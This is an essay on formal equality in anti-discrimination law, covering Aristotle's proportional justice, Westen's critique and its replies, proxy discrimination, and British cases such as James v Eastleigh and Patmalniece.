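# Treating likes alike: formal equality in anti-discrimination law, and where proxies and structural inequality escape it

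## The rule that likes be treated alike and the law built on it

Formal equality is the principle of treating like cases alike. In law it means that the same rule applies to everyone, whatever their sex, race, religion or other protected characteristic. Lawyers and philosophers usually trace the idea to Aristotle, and much of modern anti-discrimination law rests on it, including the equal protection guarantee in the US Constitution, the general principle of equal treatment in European Union law, and statutes that bar employers from paying a woman less than a man for the same job. The principle does not specify which similarities matter. An employer can apply one rule to everybody and still sort people by race if the rule depends on something correlated with race. A uniform rule can also perpetuate disadvantages that people already have. Critics who consider these failures serious have proposed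 substantive equality, the view that a rule should be assessed for its effect on people's actual position, including any existing disadvantage.

### Equality as a proportion

Aristotle set the idea out in *Book 5* of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, where his subject is how to divide goods justly. A just division, he argues, has at least four terms: two people and the two shares they receive. Call the people A and B and the shares C and D. The division is just when

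A : B = C : D

or, in words, when A's share stands to B's share as A's merit stands to B's. His lectures on politics give a commercial example. A partner who put one mina (a Greek sum of money) into a fund of a hundred should not draw as much as the partner who put in the other ninety-nine. If the fund grows to 200 minae, the formula gives the small investor 2 and the large one 198.

If A and B are equal in merit, their shares must be equal. This is the familiar half of the formula, treating likes alike. If their merits differ, their shares must differ too, which is the half about treating unlikes unalike. Aristotle regards both breaches as injustice, and writes that quarrels arise when equals get unequal shares and when unequals get equal ones. He also requires the shares to be in the same ratio as the merits, a requirement that modern versions of the formula have dropped.

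He notes a further property that matters a good deal for discrimination. If A : B = C : D, then (A + C) : (B + D) = A : B. When each person receives the share that is due, the two stand in the same relation as before. This is no problem when A and B measure real merit, but when they measure something left over from earlier unfairness, a division that satisfies the formula keeps the unfairness in place.

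Much therefore depends on what counts as merit, and Aristotle thought people disagreed about this rather than about the proportion. Everyone accepts that shares should follow merit of some sort, but democrats take it to be free status, oligarchs wealth or noble birth, and aristocrats excellence. He thought the disagreement persisted because people are bad judges in their own case and because they take a partial truth too far. The rich think that because they are unequal in wealth they are unequal in everything, and the free-born think that because they are equal in freedom they are equal in everything.

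Aristotle resolves this by asking what the good in question is for. Among equally skilled flute players, the better-born have no claim to better flutes, because birth does not improve their playing. A superb player who is plain and of low birth should still get the best instrument, even if birth and beauty are greater goods than musicianship. Aristotle applies the same reasoning to political office, which people can claim on the basis of their contribution to what a state exists to do, but not their height or complexion. Judges still use a similar test of relevance.

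The test is only as good as the beliefs people bring to it. The same lectures describe some peoples as slaves by nature and deny that slaves have any part in a life of free choice. Given those premises, excluding those peoples from politics satisfies the proportion exactly. Later critics have gone further, arguing that the formula is empty until someone supplies an outside standard of likeness.

In *Concept, Principle, and Norm*, the philosopher Thomsen doubts that the slogan "treat like cases alike" belongs to Aristotle at all, since the passage usually cited for it seems to be about giving people what they deserve. The doubt is fair as to emphasis, because Aristotle starts from merit and derives equality from it as a special case, while modern lawyers start from equality and require a reason for any departure from it.

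### The formula in modern law

Thomsen distinguishes equality *in* the law from equality *before* the law. Equality in the law concerns what the rules contain, and apartheid South Africa violated it by writing racial distinctions into its statutes. A judge who lets racial prejudice influence her reading of a race-neutral statute violates equality before the law, which concerns how officials apply the rules. Hale (2018), in *Equality and Human Rights*, a lecture she gave as President of the UK Supreme Court, treats equality before the law as part of the rule of law, the idea that everyone is subject to the same laws no matter who they are. Anti-discrimination law draws on both kinds of equality and extends the demand for equal treatment to private employers, landlords and shopkeepers.

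In the United States, the Fourteenth Amendment, ratified in 1868, forbids any state to deny a person "the equal protection of the laws". In *City of Cleburne, Tex. v. Cleburne Living Center* (1985), the US Supreme Court read that phrase as essentially a direction to treat alike all persons who are similarly situated. *Vacco v. Quill* (1997) concerned a New York law that allowed terminally ill patients to have life support withdrawn but banned helping a patient to die with drugs. A lower court had found that the state was treating like patients differently, but the Supreme Court upheld the ban, holding that states must treat like cases alike but may treat unlike cases accordingly.

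European Union law is more demanding on that last point. Without an objective justification, a public body bound by the EU principle must not treat comparable situations differently or different situations in the same way. Under this "must not", unlike the American "may", treating everyone the same can itself be a wrong. *The Essence of the Fundamental Right to Equal Treatment* (2019) describes the principle as the Aristotelian formula adjusted to the EU setting, with the core function of protecting individuals against arbitrariness. The EU's Court of Justice first developed it as an unwritten principle in early cases, including some on farm policy. It now exists alongside Article 20 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, on equality before the law, and Article 21, which bans discrimination on an open-ended list of grounds.

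Neither wording gives a court a way to decide who is like whom. In *West Virginia v. B. P. J.* (2026), justices of the US Supreme Court shared the formula but disagreed about how to apply it. West Virginia and Idaho reserve girls' and women's school sports teams for students whose biological sex is female. B. P. J., a transgender student who had taken puberty blockers and then hormones, wanted to run on the girls' teams. American courts allow a state to classify people by sex only if the classification is substantially related to an important objective, and nobody disputed that safety and fair competition are important. Six justices upheld the laws, reasoning that the sexes are not similarly situated in sport and that a state that draws a sound general line need not make exceptions for individual athletes. Three justices dissented on this point. B. P. J. claimed to belong to a small, identifiable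 group who never went through male puberty and so were similarly situated to other girls. The dissenters thought this mattered if true and would have sent the case back for a court to find the facts, but they took no view on who would win. The justices disagreed about how narrowly to define the groups before comparing them, which the rule that likes be treated alike does not settle.

Walker (2010), a member of the UK Supreme Court, recalls in the lecture *Treating like cases alike and unlike cases differently* Lord Hoffmann's remark that treating like cases alike is "a general axiom of rational behaviour". People often quote this line but tend to leave out what followed. Hoffmann doubted that stating such a banal principle could answer anything, because the real issue is what counts as a valid reason for treating people differently.

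### The working terms

Statutes supply part of the answer by listing reasons that do not count. A *protected characteristic* is a trait, such as sex, race or disability, that the law forbids as a basis for certain decisions. A landlady may turn away a lodger for playing the drums but not for being black.

*Direct discrimination*, which American lawyers call disparate treatment, means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, as when a pub refuses to serve women. To prove it, a claimant normally has to compare herself with a *comparator*, a real or imagined person who is like her except for the protected characteristic. A cashier who earns less than the man at the next till can use him as her comparator. Sometimes the choice is trivial. Walker observes that when a woman protests that "you wouldn't have said that to a man", any man can serve as the comparator. In harder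 cases the choice settles the outcome, because the claim fails if the defendant can show that the two people differed in some relevant way.

*Indirect discrimination*, called disparate impact in the United States, means applying a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without adequate justification. For example, a school's ban on all headgear might keep out only a Sikh boy who wears a turban. *Justification* means showing that the rule pursues a legitimate aim by proportionate means. A bus company that requires good eyesight will reject more older applicants than younger ones, but it obviously needs drivers who can see well. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the American case from which the doctrine spread, the employer used an aptitude test that black workers disproportionately failed, and it lost because it could not show that the business needed the test.

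A *proxy* is a feature that stands in for another because the two are correlated. In a segregated city, a shop that delivers only to certain postcodes is more or less choosing its customers by ethnicity. *Proxy discrimination* is disadvantaging a protected group through a proxy, whether or not on purpose. *Structural inequality* is group disadvantage that many institutions and past practices produce together, with no single decision-maker responsible. If banks once refused mortgages to black families, the grandchildren may start out with less money and worse schools even though no one has ever turned them down.

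Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2024), in *The Neutrality Fallacy*, match the two doctrines to the two halves of Aristotle's formula. The ban on direct discrimination reflects the demand to treat likes alike. The ban on indirect discrimination partly reflects the demand to treat unlikes unalike, because it obliges employers to recognise that the same rule can affect people in different situations differently. But a defendant with a good enough justification may still treat unlike people the same.

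### What speaks for formal equality

Predictability is the clearest advantage of formal equality. When a rule applies to everyone on its stated terms, people know in advance how it will apply to them, and a judge can check whether an official followed it without first deciding what a just society looks like. The majority in *B. P. J.* relied heavily on this advantage, writing that once courts start weighing individual heights, hormones and lung capacities, the questions become endless and yield few principled answers.

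The same feature limits favouritism. Hans Kelsen, the Austrian legal theorist, dismissed equality before the law as mere legality, meaning that officials must draw no distinction that the law does not draw. Even so, that rule is worth having. A tax inspector who lets friends off breaches it, as does a licensing clerk who is slower with one religion's applications, and the victim does not need a theory of justice to complain.

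The rule also protects individuals from unequal treatment justified by claims about groups. Education authorities in Hong Kong once graded girls and boys separately so that equal numbers of each would go on to a more advanced level of schooling. Because girls did better on average, a girl with, say, 60 per cent might miss out while a boy with 55 per cent went through. A judge held this discriminatory because the legislation was meant to protect individuals, not groups. At Prague Airport, British immigration officers questioned Roma travellers far more rigorously than others, on the ground that Roma were more likely to be seeking asylum. The generalisation may well have been accurate, but the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, found the practice unlawful. It adopted a lower-court judge's reasoning that acting on a stereotype can be direct discrimination even when the stereotype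 is true.

This protection also covers members of majority groups. Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman who had worked for Ohio's youth services department for more than twenty years, sued it for discrimination. The appeals court for her region required plaintiffs from majority groups to meet a higher standard of evidence. SCOTUSblog's *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025) records that the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that requirement. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote, as PBS reported, that Congress had set "the same protections for every 'individual'", majority or minority. Lawyers call such protection symmetric, and some other legal systems have moved towards asymmetric protection.

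Predictability and individual treatment can conflict, though defenders of formal equality do not always admit it. A predictable rule is general, and a general rule will misdescribe somebody. In *B. P. J.*, the majority relied on the generality of rules and the dissent on the requirement that government treat citizens as individuals, both of which are principles of formal equality.

The strongest point in the principle's favour is its record against laws and customs that discriminated openly. Hale, in a judgment that Walker quotes, recalled a Britain in which a landlady could lawfully put a "no blacks" notice in her window and an employer might automatically pay a woman three quarters of a man's wage for the same work. Like the flute argument, her objection was about relevance: these things were wrong because sex and colour were irrelevant to who would make a good tenant or do the job well.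 In *United States v. Virginia* (1996), the US Supreme Court used similar reasoning against the Virginia Military Institute, a state college that admitted only men. Most women might not want its harsh regime, but the state could not refuse those who had the will and the capacity for it. The principle also applies where nobody intends to discriminate. Birmingham City Council had inherited grammar schools with 540 places a year for boys and 360 for girls. It was in breach of the law even though it had no wish to keep the imbalance and could not fix it quickly.

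### Proxies and inherited disadvantage

In all these cases the sex or race of the people affected was visible, either in the rule itself or in how officials applied it. Formal equality is much less effective when the trait is not visible. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, imagines a company that wants software to pick out good job applicants and defines a good employee as someone who is rarely late. Suppose that poorer people live further from the city centre and suffer more from traffic and late trains, and that people with an immigrant background are on average poorer. The company then marks down people with an immigrant background, even those who outperform their colleagues in other respects. It has applied the same standard to everyone, and may have done so without anyone there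 thinking about ethnicity. The applicants could claim indirect discrimination, but the company has a serious reason to want punctual staff, so it may be able to justify the criterion. Much therefore depends on whether a court will treat a close enough proxy as the protected characteristic itself, which would make the case one of direct discrimination.

Inherited disadvantage is a separate difficulty because it can arise even when the rule measures exactly what it is meant to measure. In the 1980s a British medical school built a program to sort applications, modelled on its own past admission files. The program marked down women and people with an immigrant background because the staff who made the earlier decisions had done so. The *British Medical Journal* commented at the time that the program was "not introducing new bias but merely reflecting that already in the ...".

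Pay offers a simple example of this mechanism. Suppose an employer offers every recruit 10 per cent more than their last salary. A man who earned 30,000 euros gets 33,000, and a woman who earned 27,000 in a trade that underpays women gets 29,700. The same rule applies to both, and the ratio between their salaries stays at ten to nine, as follows from Aristotle's algebra, but the gap grows from 3,000 to 3,300 euros. Weerts and colleagues use past salary as an example of a neutral criterion that could amount to indirect sex discrimination, and the EU's Pay Transparency Directive of 2023 now forbids employers to ask applicants about their pay history.

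Other inherited disadvantages are harder to remove by law. Equal pay law compares a woman only with men who do equal work or work of equal value, so a court may find nothing unlawful in low wages across a mostly female sector such as healthcare. Employers can hardly stop asking about education either, and Weerts and colleagues point out that a court could accept differences in educational attainment as an objective justification for a hiring procedure, even where past discrimination partly explains why one group has fewer qualifications than another.

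## Whether the rule says anything without a standard of likeness

Lord Hoffmann complained that "treat like cases alike" is banal. The American law professor Peter Westen went further in *The Empty Idea of Equality*, a 1982 article in the *Harvard Law Review*. He argued that the principle has survived for thousands of years because it has no content, and that lawyers should stop using it.

This mattered a good deal in American courts. In 1927 Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes dismissed an equality claim as a constitutional lawyer's last resort. By the time Westen wrote, equality had become the first argument lawyers made, and he thought it might absorb claims that they had once framed as rights. The article still has readers, and an Israeli law journal republished it in Hebrew as *השוויון הריק מתוכן* (2023).

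### Westen's argument in steps

1. The principle requires us to treat alike people who are alike, so everything depends on what "alike" means.
2. It cannot mean alike in every respect. Only abstractions such as numbers and geometrical figures are alike in that way, so the principle would apply to nobody.
3. It cannot mean alike in some respect either. Any two people share something, as do any two objects, so the principle would require the same treatment for everyone and everything.
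4. "Alike" must therefore mean morally alike in some particular respect. Nature contains no such categories. People create them by adopting a standard that prescribes a certain treatment for certain people.
5. Anyone who applies that standard to each person in turn will already have treated like people alike. The principle of equality adds nothing.
6. The superfluous step also does harm, because people forget that equality is borrowing its content from elsewhere. Lawyers should argue directly about who has a right to what.

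Suppose a town gives a free bus pass to everyone over 65, and two residents are 70. A clerk who checks each resident's age against the rule will give both a pass without comparing them with each other. If she gives a pass to only one, the other can complain that she broke the rule, and mentioning that the first resident got a pass adds nothing to the complaint.

Step 4 avoids the familiar mistake of drawing a moral conclusion from facts alone. We cannot infer how anyone ought to treat two people from the fact that they are the same height. In Westen's account, the standard provides the moral premise that such a conclusion needs.

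Steps 1 to 4 are very hard to dispute, and few critics tried. Decades later, Schauer's *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike* still called the maxim a "largely useless tautology" unless someone supplies a criterion of likeness. Step 6 is weaker. In *Comment on "Empty Ideas"*, a response published the same year as Westen's article, the law professor Steven Burton pointed out that Westen had no empirical evidence that talk of equality confuses people more than talk of rights does. Critics have mainly disputed step 5.

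### Insufficient, or unnecessary?

*In Defense of Equality* (Chemerinsky, 1983) replied that Westen had proved only the obvious point that equality is insufficient by itself. Chemerinsky thought equality was still necessary because no other concept explains why treating people differently matters at all.

We can test this by removing the bus-pass rule. The clerk now has a box of spare passes and gives them to residents she likes. Nobody has a right to a pass, so there is no standard to check her conduct against, but the residents she leaves out still have an obvious complaint about how she treated the others. Chemerinsky's claim that *only* equality explains this is too strong, since they could also object that public officials should not act on whim. But comparison does seem to matter here, even though nobody has a right to a pass.

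Westen had already rejected a closely related view, the presumption that everyone should get the same treatment unless there is a good reason for a difference. He thought it incoherent and inconsistent with the maxim it was supposed to express. It is inconsistent because half of Aristotle's formula requires different treatment for people who differ, so sameness cannot be the default. But Chemerinsky's point does not depend on the presumption. It requires only that officials owe a reason to the people they treat worse than others.

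Westen's rejoinder, *The Meaning of Equality in Law, Science, Math, and Morals* (1983), used the line "all men are created equal" from the Declaration of Independence to argue that equality is empty by definition. Two sticks can be equal in length or in weight, but they cannot simply be equal. Men, too, can be equal only in some respect, and many people who admired the Declaration's sentence also owned slaves. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that the word "equal" carries its own measure. It is a weaker answer to another of Chemerinsky's charges, that Westen had merely hidden equality under a different label.

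Westen defines a right as any claim that a person or group can justly make, except the claim that likes should be treated alike. Any claim with content therefore counts as a right by definition. Kent Greenawalt, a legal philosopher at Columbia, objected. He separated the formal principle, that equals should receive equal treatment, from what he called substantive principles of equality, such as "siblings should be treated equally" or "racial differences should be considered irrelevant". Westen does not count these as principles of equality. Greenawalt's term covers any principle that specifies who should count as equal. It is broader than what critics of formal equality call substantive equality, which concerns a rule's effects on people's actual position.

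This quarrel is only partly about words. No girl in Birmingham had a right to a grammar school place as such. The council could have treated girls and boys equally by raising the girls' 360 places to the boys' 540 or by cutting the boys' places to 360, though the cut would not have helped any girl. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality, and it is serious. It also shows that the girls' claim was about the relation between the two numbers, so a right to a particular number of places could not replace it. Westen accepts that some rights depend on comparison and can call this one of them, but then his use of the word "right" already includes the idea of equality.

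### The second twin

Hellman (2014), in *Equality Under the Law*, endorses a better example from Greenawalt. Identical twins with identical backgrounds each commit a burglary, and they are equally to blame. It is unclear whether the right sentence is probation or prison. One judge gives the first twin probation. A second judge, sentencing the other twin, believes both belong in prison. Greenawalt argues that the second judge still has a reason to choose probation, because she accepts that the twins are alike in every way that matters.

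The maxim is not empty, because it rules out some combinations of sentences. If each of two twins can receive one of two sentences, there are four combinations, and the maxim rules out the two in which the twins are sentenced differently. If each of ten equally culpable burglars can receive probation or prison, there are 1,024 combinations, and the maxim allows only two, probation for everyone or prison for everyone.

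This shows where Westen's argument is weak. Step 4 conflates the standard for deciding who is alike with the standard for deciding what they should get. In the bus-pass case, a single rule settles both. For the twins, culpability makes them alike but does not determine their sentence, so the maxim adds the requirement that they receive the same one. It does not settle which of the two remaining combinations is right, and it applies only once somebody has decided that culpability is what counts.

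How much weight should the second judge give it? If the first twin had gone to prison and the second judge favoured probation, the maxim would support prison just as strongly, but few people would find it as persuasive. The original example evidently appeals partly because we sympathise with the second twin, who would otherwise do worse than his brother. Westen could fairly say that this twin has a substantive right, perhaps a right not to be treated worse because of which judge he drew.

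The dispute matters for precedent, the practice by which courts follow earlier decisions. Lyons (1985), in *Formal Justice and Judicial Precedent*, challenges the argument that the maxim requires courts to follow precedent, noting that this argument would provide some justification for following every precedent, however regrettable. *Precedent and Fairness* defends fairness as a reason for a court to follow its own decisions even when it believes they were wrong. A narrower position seems safer. Marmor (2005), in *Should Like Cases Be Treated Alike?*, holds that the interesting cases for the maxim are those in which the available reasons do not fully determine the decision. The twins' case fits that description because it was unclear from the start which sentence was right. If the first judge had made a plain mistake, such as jailing someone for a crime that carries only a fine, consistency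 would be a poor reason to repeat it.

### Are rules any better off?

Burton challenged step 5 on different grounds. Westen assumes that a standard's terms settle how to apply it, so nobody needs to compare cases. Burton imagines two state laws, one against hanging the Governor in effigy and the other against hanging anyone, including the Governor. Burton asks whether the First Amendment, which forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech", protects either act. Neither act involves speaking, both can express a political opinion, and both harm the Governor's interests.

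Every lawyer knows that hanging an effigy counts as speech and hanging the Governor does not, but lawyers don't deduce this from the word "speech". Burton's explanation is that they compare cases. Hanging an effigy is more like giving a lecture against the Governor's policies, and hanging the Governor is more like murdering one's spouse. So if equality reduces to rules, rules reduce in turn to judgements of likeness, and the analysis goes back and forth without end. Burton concludes that an argument that would remove both equality and rules from law proves too much.

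This defends equality only by showing that rules have the same problem, without solving it for equality. Burton concedes that someone still has to decide which likenesses count. But he is right that judges rarely have a complete standard before they start comparing. In *B. P. J.*, the justices could not settle who was "similarly situated" before looking at the athletes, because the dispute was about which athletes to group together.

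### What happens when likeness comes in degrees

Most of this debate used no mathematics. In an unpublished 2018 paper, *Should Like Cases Be Decided Alike?*, the legal scholar Benjamin Johnson tried out formal versions of the maxim drawn from Aristotle, John Rawls, H. L. A. Hart and Ronald Dworkin. He concluded that, as a matter of theory, the maxim is "always either unhelpful or pernicious". The published article of the same title (Johnson and Jordan, 2025) reaches a different conclusion. It derives from the maxim both Aristotle's proportionality and Dworkin's principle of integrity, which requires a government to apply to everybody the standards of justice that it applies to anybody. Because the maxim has these consequences, it is not vacuous.

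A toy model, which is not theirs, makes the link with proportionality less surprising. Give each person a number *m* for merit and write *s(m)* for that person's share. If the maxim covers only exact likeness, people with the same merit must get the same share, and nothing follows about anyone else. The shares could rise with merit, fall with it or jump about. Suppose instead that likeness comes in degrees, and that differences in shares must match differences in merit at some fixed rate *k*:

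|s(m) − s(n)| = k × |m − n|

If we also assume that zero merit earns nothing and that greater merit never earns less, setting *n* to zero gives *s(m) = k × m*. So for any two people with merits A and B, s(A) : s(B) = A : B, which is Aristotle's proportion. In his example of the commercial fund, where the partners put in 1 and 99 minae, *k* is 2.

Johnson and Jordan object that the maxim decides far more cases than we would want, and in ways that most philosophers and legal theorists would find untenable. The toy model has the same problem. The treasurer's payment to the small investor fixes *k*, and therefore every other payment. If he pays her 3 minae by mistake, consistency requires him to pay her partner 297, but the fund holds only 200.

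Yes-or-no decisions raise a different problem. Suppose a lender regards two applicants as alike if their incomes are within 100 euros of each other, and it has approved someone who earns 40,000 euros. It must then approve an applicant who earns 39,900, and therefore one who earns 39,800. After 400 such steps, it must approve people with no income. The lender can avoid this by setting a minimum income, but then it will treat applicants just above and just below the minimum differently, although they are nearly identical.

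The maxim is therefore empty on one reading and too demanding on another, and on both it needs an outside standard. Someone has to define merit and decide how to measure differences in it. Designers of machine-learning systems who define fairness as similar outputs for similar people also have to supply a standard of similarity.

### Two loan applicants

Ana and Ben each earn 40,000 euros a year and each want to borrow 10,000. Ana has 60,000 in savings and Ben has 2,000. Three lenders apply three different standards, each without exception:

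| Lender's standard | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Income of at least 35,000 | Approved | Approved |
| Income plus a tenth of savings comes to at least 42,000 | Approved (46,000) | Refused (40,200) |
| Income of at least 35,000 and savings below 5,000 | Refused | Approved |

All three lenders treat like applicants alike. The first thinks Ana and Ben are alike and that it would be wrong to refuse either. The second and third think the two are unlike, but disagree about which should get the money. Nothing in the maxim favours one lender over another.

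Aristotle's test for the flutes helps a little. If a loan is meant to earn interest at low risk, Ana's savings count in her favor because she can draw on them if she loses her job. They count against her if the lender is a charity that exists to help people without family money. But this only moves the disagreement to the purpose of lending, and a commercial bank will not accept the charity's answer.

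Attractive standards of likeness can also be impossible to satisfy together. Hellman's example is the taxation of married couples. Suppose a person's first 20,000 of income is free of tax and the rest is taxed at 40 per cent. In one couple a single partner earns 80,000; in another, each partner earns 40,000. If the state taxes people as individuals, the first couple owes 24,000 and the second 16,000, although their joint incomes are the same. If the state instead charges each married couple 20,000, the first saves 4,000 by marrying and the second loses 4,000, so the state no longer treats married and unmarried couples alike. A flat rate with no allowance would remove both differences but give up progressive taxation, which is itself an attempt at equality, so a legislature has to choose which likes to treat unalike.

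### Protected characteristics as part of a standard

Anti-discrimination statutes make some of these choices in advance. A law against refusing loans because of race picks out one difference between people and forbids lenders to act on it. Westen's argument is compatible with such a law. In a passage that Burton quotes, Westen writes that rights of race and sex, like rights of speech and religion, must be stated "without reference to 'likes' or 'equals.'" A right not to be refused a loan because of one's race has content even if nobody uses the word "equality." Comparators are still useful as evidence. A cashier who compares her pay with that of the man at the next till is trying to show that her sex explains the difference.

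But a list of forbidden reasons is only part of a standard, because it leaves every other reason available. Suppose Ben is black and Ana is white, and Ben has little saved partly because lenders refused mortgages to his grandparents. None of the three standards in the table mentions race. If Ben sues the second lender for direct discrimination, the lender will argue that his proper comparator is a white applicant with the same income and the same 2,000 in savings, whom it would also have refused. Ben will argue that his proper comparator is Ana. The statute excludes race as a reason but does not specify whether savings count.

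A claim of indirect discrimination helps Ben more. If he can show that the savings rule puts black applicants at a particular disadvantage, the lender has to justify it, perhaps with evidence that savings predict repayment. The court then has to judge whether the evidence is good enough and whether a less damaging rule would serve the same purpose. None of that follows from treating likes alike, but the law does at least make the lender defend its choice of standard.

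General guarantees of equality are more vulnerable to Westen's argument than statutes that list protected characteristics. The US Constitution promises "the equal protection of the laws" without naming any characteristics. Cohen, in *Is Equal Protection Like Oakland?*, summarises Westen's diagnosis of equal protection with Gertrude Stein's remark about that city, "there is no there there". Judges have had to develop their own standards of likeness, such as the test for laws that classify people by sex. The EU Charter does list grounds, but the list is open-ended, so its judges also have to decide what else belongs on it.

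Some people think a general guarantee of equality can work with less added to it. The judge and legal scholar Guido Calabresi, in *The Proper Role of Equality in Constitutional Adjudication*, proposes using equality to protect fundamental rights that the US Constitution does not specifically mention. Courts would strike down a law that burdens such a right for some people but not for the majority that passed it. As with the twins, a court could require the majority to live under the restrictions it imposes on others without deciding how far the right extends.

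The test works well against a law that names its victims, but a majority can get round it by banning something it has no wish to do. Hellman illustrates the problem with Anatole France's remark that the law, in its majestic equality, forbids rich and poor alike to sleep under bridges. A judge who looks only at the wording will find that the ban burdens everyone. She can find that it burdens the poor in particular only if she decides that having somewhere else to sleep is a relevant difference.

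## A swimming pool and a civil service exam in Britain: when a proxy counts as discrimination

A rule can burden a group without mentioning it, as the ban on sleeping under bridges burdens the poor. In the 1980s the borough council in Eastleigh, a town in southern England, let anyone who had reached the state pension age swim free at its leisure centre. The rule did not mention sex, but women then reached pension age at 60 and men at 65. Mr and Mrs James were both 61, so she got in free and he had to pay 75p.

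Mr James sued under the Sex Discrimination Act 1975, which forbade treating people less favourably "on the ground of" their sex. He won *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* in the House of Lords in 1990, by three votes to two. British judges still turn to the case when deciding whether a neutral-looking criterion amounts to a protected characteristic. Lord Phillips set out both sides of the case at length in the UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of E) v Governing Body of JFS* (2009).

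### "But for his sex"

The Court of Appeal had sided with the council because the rule was meant to help people who were short of money, male or female, and retirement usually reduces income. Lord Bridge, who gave the leading opinion in the House of Lords, rejected this reliance on the council's reason. He borrowed a test from Lord Goff's opinion in the Birmingham grammar schools case, which was whether the claimant would have received the same treatment but for his sex. A woman of 61 in otherwise the same position as Mr James would have swum free, so the council had discriminated directly.

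The result depends on what we hold constant. Mr James was not yet a pensioner, and a woman who was not yet a pensioner would also have paid 75p. On that comparison, the council treated like people alike. The case note *Result Decides Discrimination not Motive* reproduces Lord Bridge's answer that "pensionable age" is only shorthand for 60 in a woman and 65 in a man, and that using the shorthand makes no legal difference. A comparison between non-pensioners therefore already treats the sexes differently. Westen was right that the maxim supplies no standard of likeness, but under *James* a defendant cannot choose a standard that includes the forbidden reason under another name.

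The council's good intentions were no defence either. Lord Goff had pointed out in the Birmingham case that if motive were a defence, an employer could turn women away and cite customer preference, cost or a wish to avoid controversy. Westminster City Council had earlier lost a case in which it dismissed a black road sweeper to avert industrial action, after a trade union objected to the appointment on racial grounds.

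The two dissenters thought the majority had misdescribed what happened at the pool. Lord Griffiths wrote that the council refused Mr James free entry because he was not an old age pensioner and could presumably afford 75p, not because he was a man. Lord Lowry added that a "ground", in ordinary speech, is a reason on which somebody acts. On that reading, a court has to ask whether the claimant's sex was a consideration in the decision, so the decision-maker's thoughts are always relevant.

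The dissenters were probably right about ordinary speech. But their approach would allow any organisation to adopt someone else's discriminatory dividing line, as long as it did not think about sex when doing so. The majority's test depends on facts that an outsider can check, which is one of the main attractions of formal equality.

The ruling made the council liable for copying the state's unequal pension ages, but it left those ages in place. Hansard (1990), the record of debates in Parliament, shows that Eastleigh's MP, Sir David Price, asked that June what the government would now do about state pensions. The minister, Gillian Shephard, replied that the case was about concessions by age and had no effect on social security law. The state pension ages remained unequal for decades. The ruling also did not entitle Mr James to a free swim at 61, since the council could have complied by making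 women wait until 65.

A later case shows how strict the rule can be. JFS, a popular Jewish school in London, gave preference to children whom the Office of the Chief Rabbi recognised as Jewish, either through their mother's line or through an Orthodox conversion. It refused a boy whose Italian mother had converted before his birth through a non-Orthodox synagogue. He and his parents practised Judaism, and nobody accused the school of hostility to Italians. The UK Supreme Court (2009) still held, by five votes to four, that the school had discriminated directly on the ground of ethnic origin. Lord Phillips said he was not criticising the school morally. He thought English law might well be defective because it did not allow direct discrimination to be justified, even where a policy catered for the special needs of a minority.

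Lord Phillips also found the words "but for" unhelpful and preferred to ask which facts the discriminator had treated as decisive. Suppose a shopkeeper tells a customer who is both black and fat, "I do not serve people like you." A court needs to know which of those two facts led to the refusal, but it need not ask why that fact bothered the shopkeeper.

Age is an exception to the bar on justifying direct discrimination. In the Employment Appeal Tribunal's *Donkor v The Royal Bank of Scotland*, the judge applied *James* to a bank employee over 50 who could have applied for early retirement after taking voluntary redundancy. Because only employees over 50 had that option, relying on it meant relying on age. The judge sent the case back for a decision on whether the discrimination was justified.

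### Exact, one-way and partial proxies

Lord Bridge's argument about shorthand works because pension age was an *exact proxy* for sex among people aged 60 to 64. Everyone under 60 paid and everyone 65 or over swam free, but between those ages every woman swam free and every man paid.

A *one-way* proxy is looser. Everybody in one group satisfies the criterion, but so do some people in the other. With a *partial* proxy, some members of each group satisfy it and some do not, in different proportions. These invented figures show what happens when 100 women and 100 men apply for a benefit under each kind of rule:

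| Kind of proxy | Women accepted | Men accepted | Women as a share of those accepted | Men as a share of those refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 100 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| One-way | 100 | 30 | 77% | 100% |
| Partial | 70 | 40 | 64% | 67% |

A man who loses out under the one-way rule is in the same position as one who loses out under the exact rule. Every woman got the benefit, so he would have got it but for his sex, even though 30 other men got it too. Under the partial rule, we can say only that a woman had a better chance.

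The "but for" test therefore treats one-way proxies like exact ones, but the courts have not always done so. The UK Supreme Court's *Patmalniece v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2011) concerned a Latvian woman who had worked for about 40 years before moving to Britain in 2000. She had not worked since and was living on a Latvian pension of between £50 and £170 a month. In 2005 she claimed state pension credit, a means-tested benefit, and the government refused because she had no right to reside in the United Kingdom. British citizens have that right automatically, and Irish citizens qualified through their right to live in Ireland. Other EU nationals had to acquire a right to reside, for example by working.

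Mrs Patmalniece would have passed if she had been British. But the Court of Appeal held that the discrimination was only indirect, because some nationals of other EU states also passed, and the Supreme Court agreed. This classification decided the case because the government had conceded that it could not justify direct discrimination. Brown (2011) explains in *Case Comment* that the court, with Lord Walker dissenting, accepted the wish to prevent "social tourism" as a justification independent of nationality.

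The justices relied on *Bressol*, a 2010 decision of the EU's Court of Justice. Many French students were crossing the border to study in French-speaking Belgium, and the authorities there limited non-residents to 30 per cent of places on certain medical and paramedical courses. To count as a resident, a student needed a main home in Belgium and either a right to remain there permanently or another qualifying link. Belgians automatically had the right to remain. Eleanor Sharpston, the Advocate General who gave the court independent advice, argued that this second condition discriminated directly. The judges treated the scheme as indirect discrimination and left a Belgian court to decide whether protecting public health justified it.

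The best defence of both rulings is that the judges considered the conditions together. A Belgian living in Paris could fail the requirement of a home in Belgium, and a British citizen just back from decades abroad could fail the British requirement of habitual residence, so each scheme as a whole was only a partial proxy for nationality. But this defence is weak in Mrs Patmalniece's case, because the government turned her down on the one condition that no British citizen could fail.

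Her case is also hard to fit into a neat statement of the law. In *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024) say that the British test of "exact correspondence" requires everyone disadvantaged by the criterion to have the protected characteristic, but doesn't require everyone with the characteristic to be disadvantaged. *James* fits this test well, since men over 65 lost nothing. *Patmalniece* fits it too if we consider only the right to reside and set aside the special position of the Irish.

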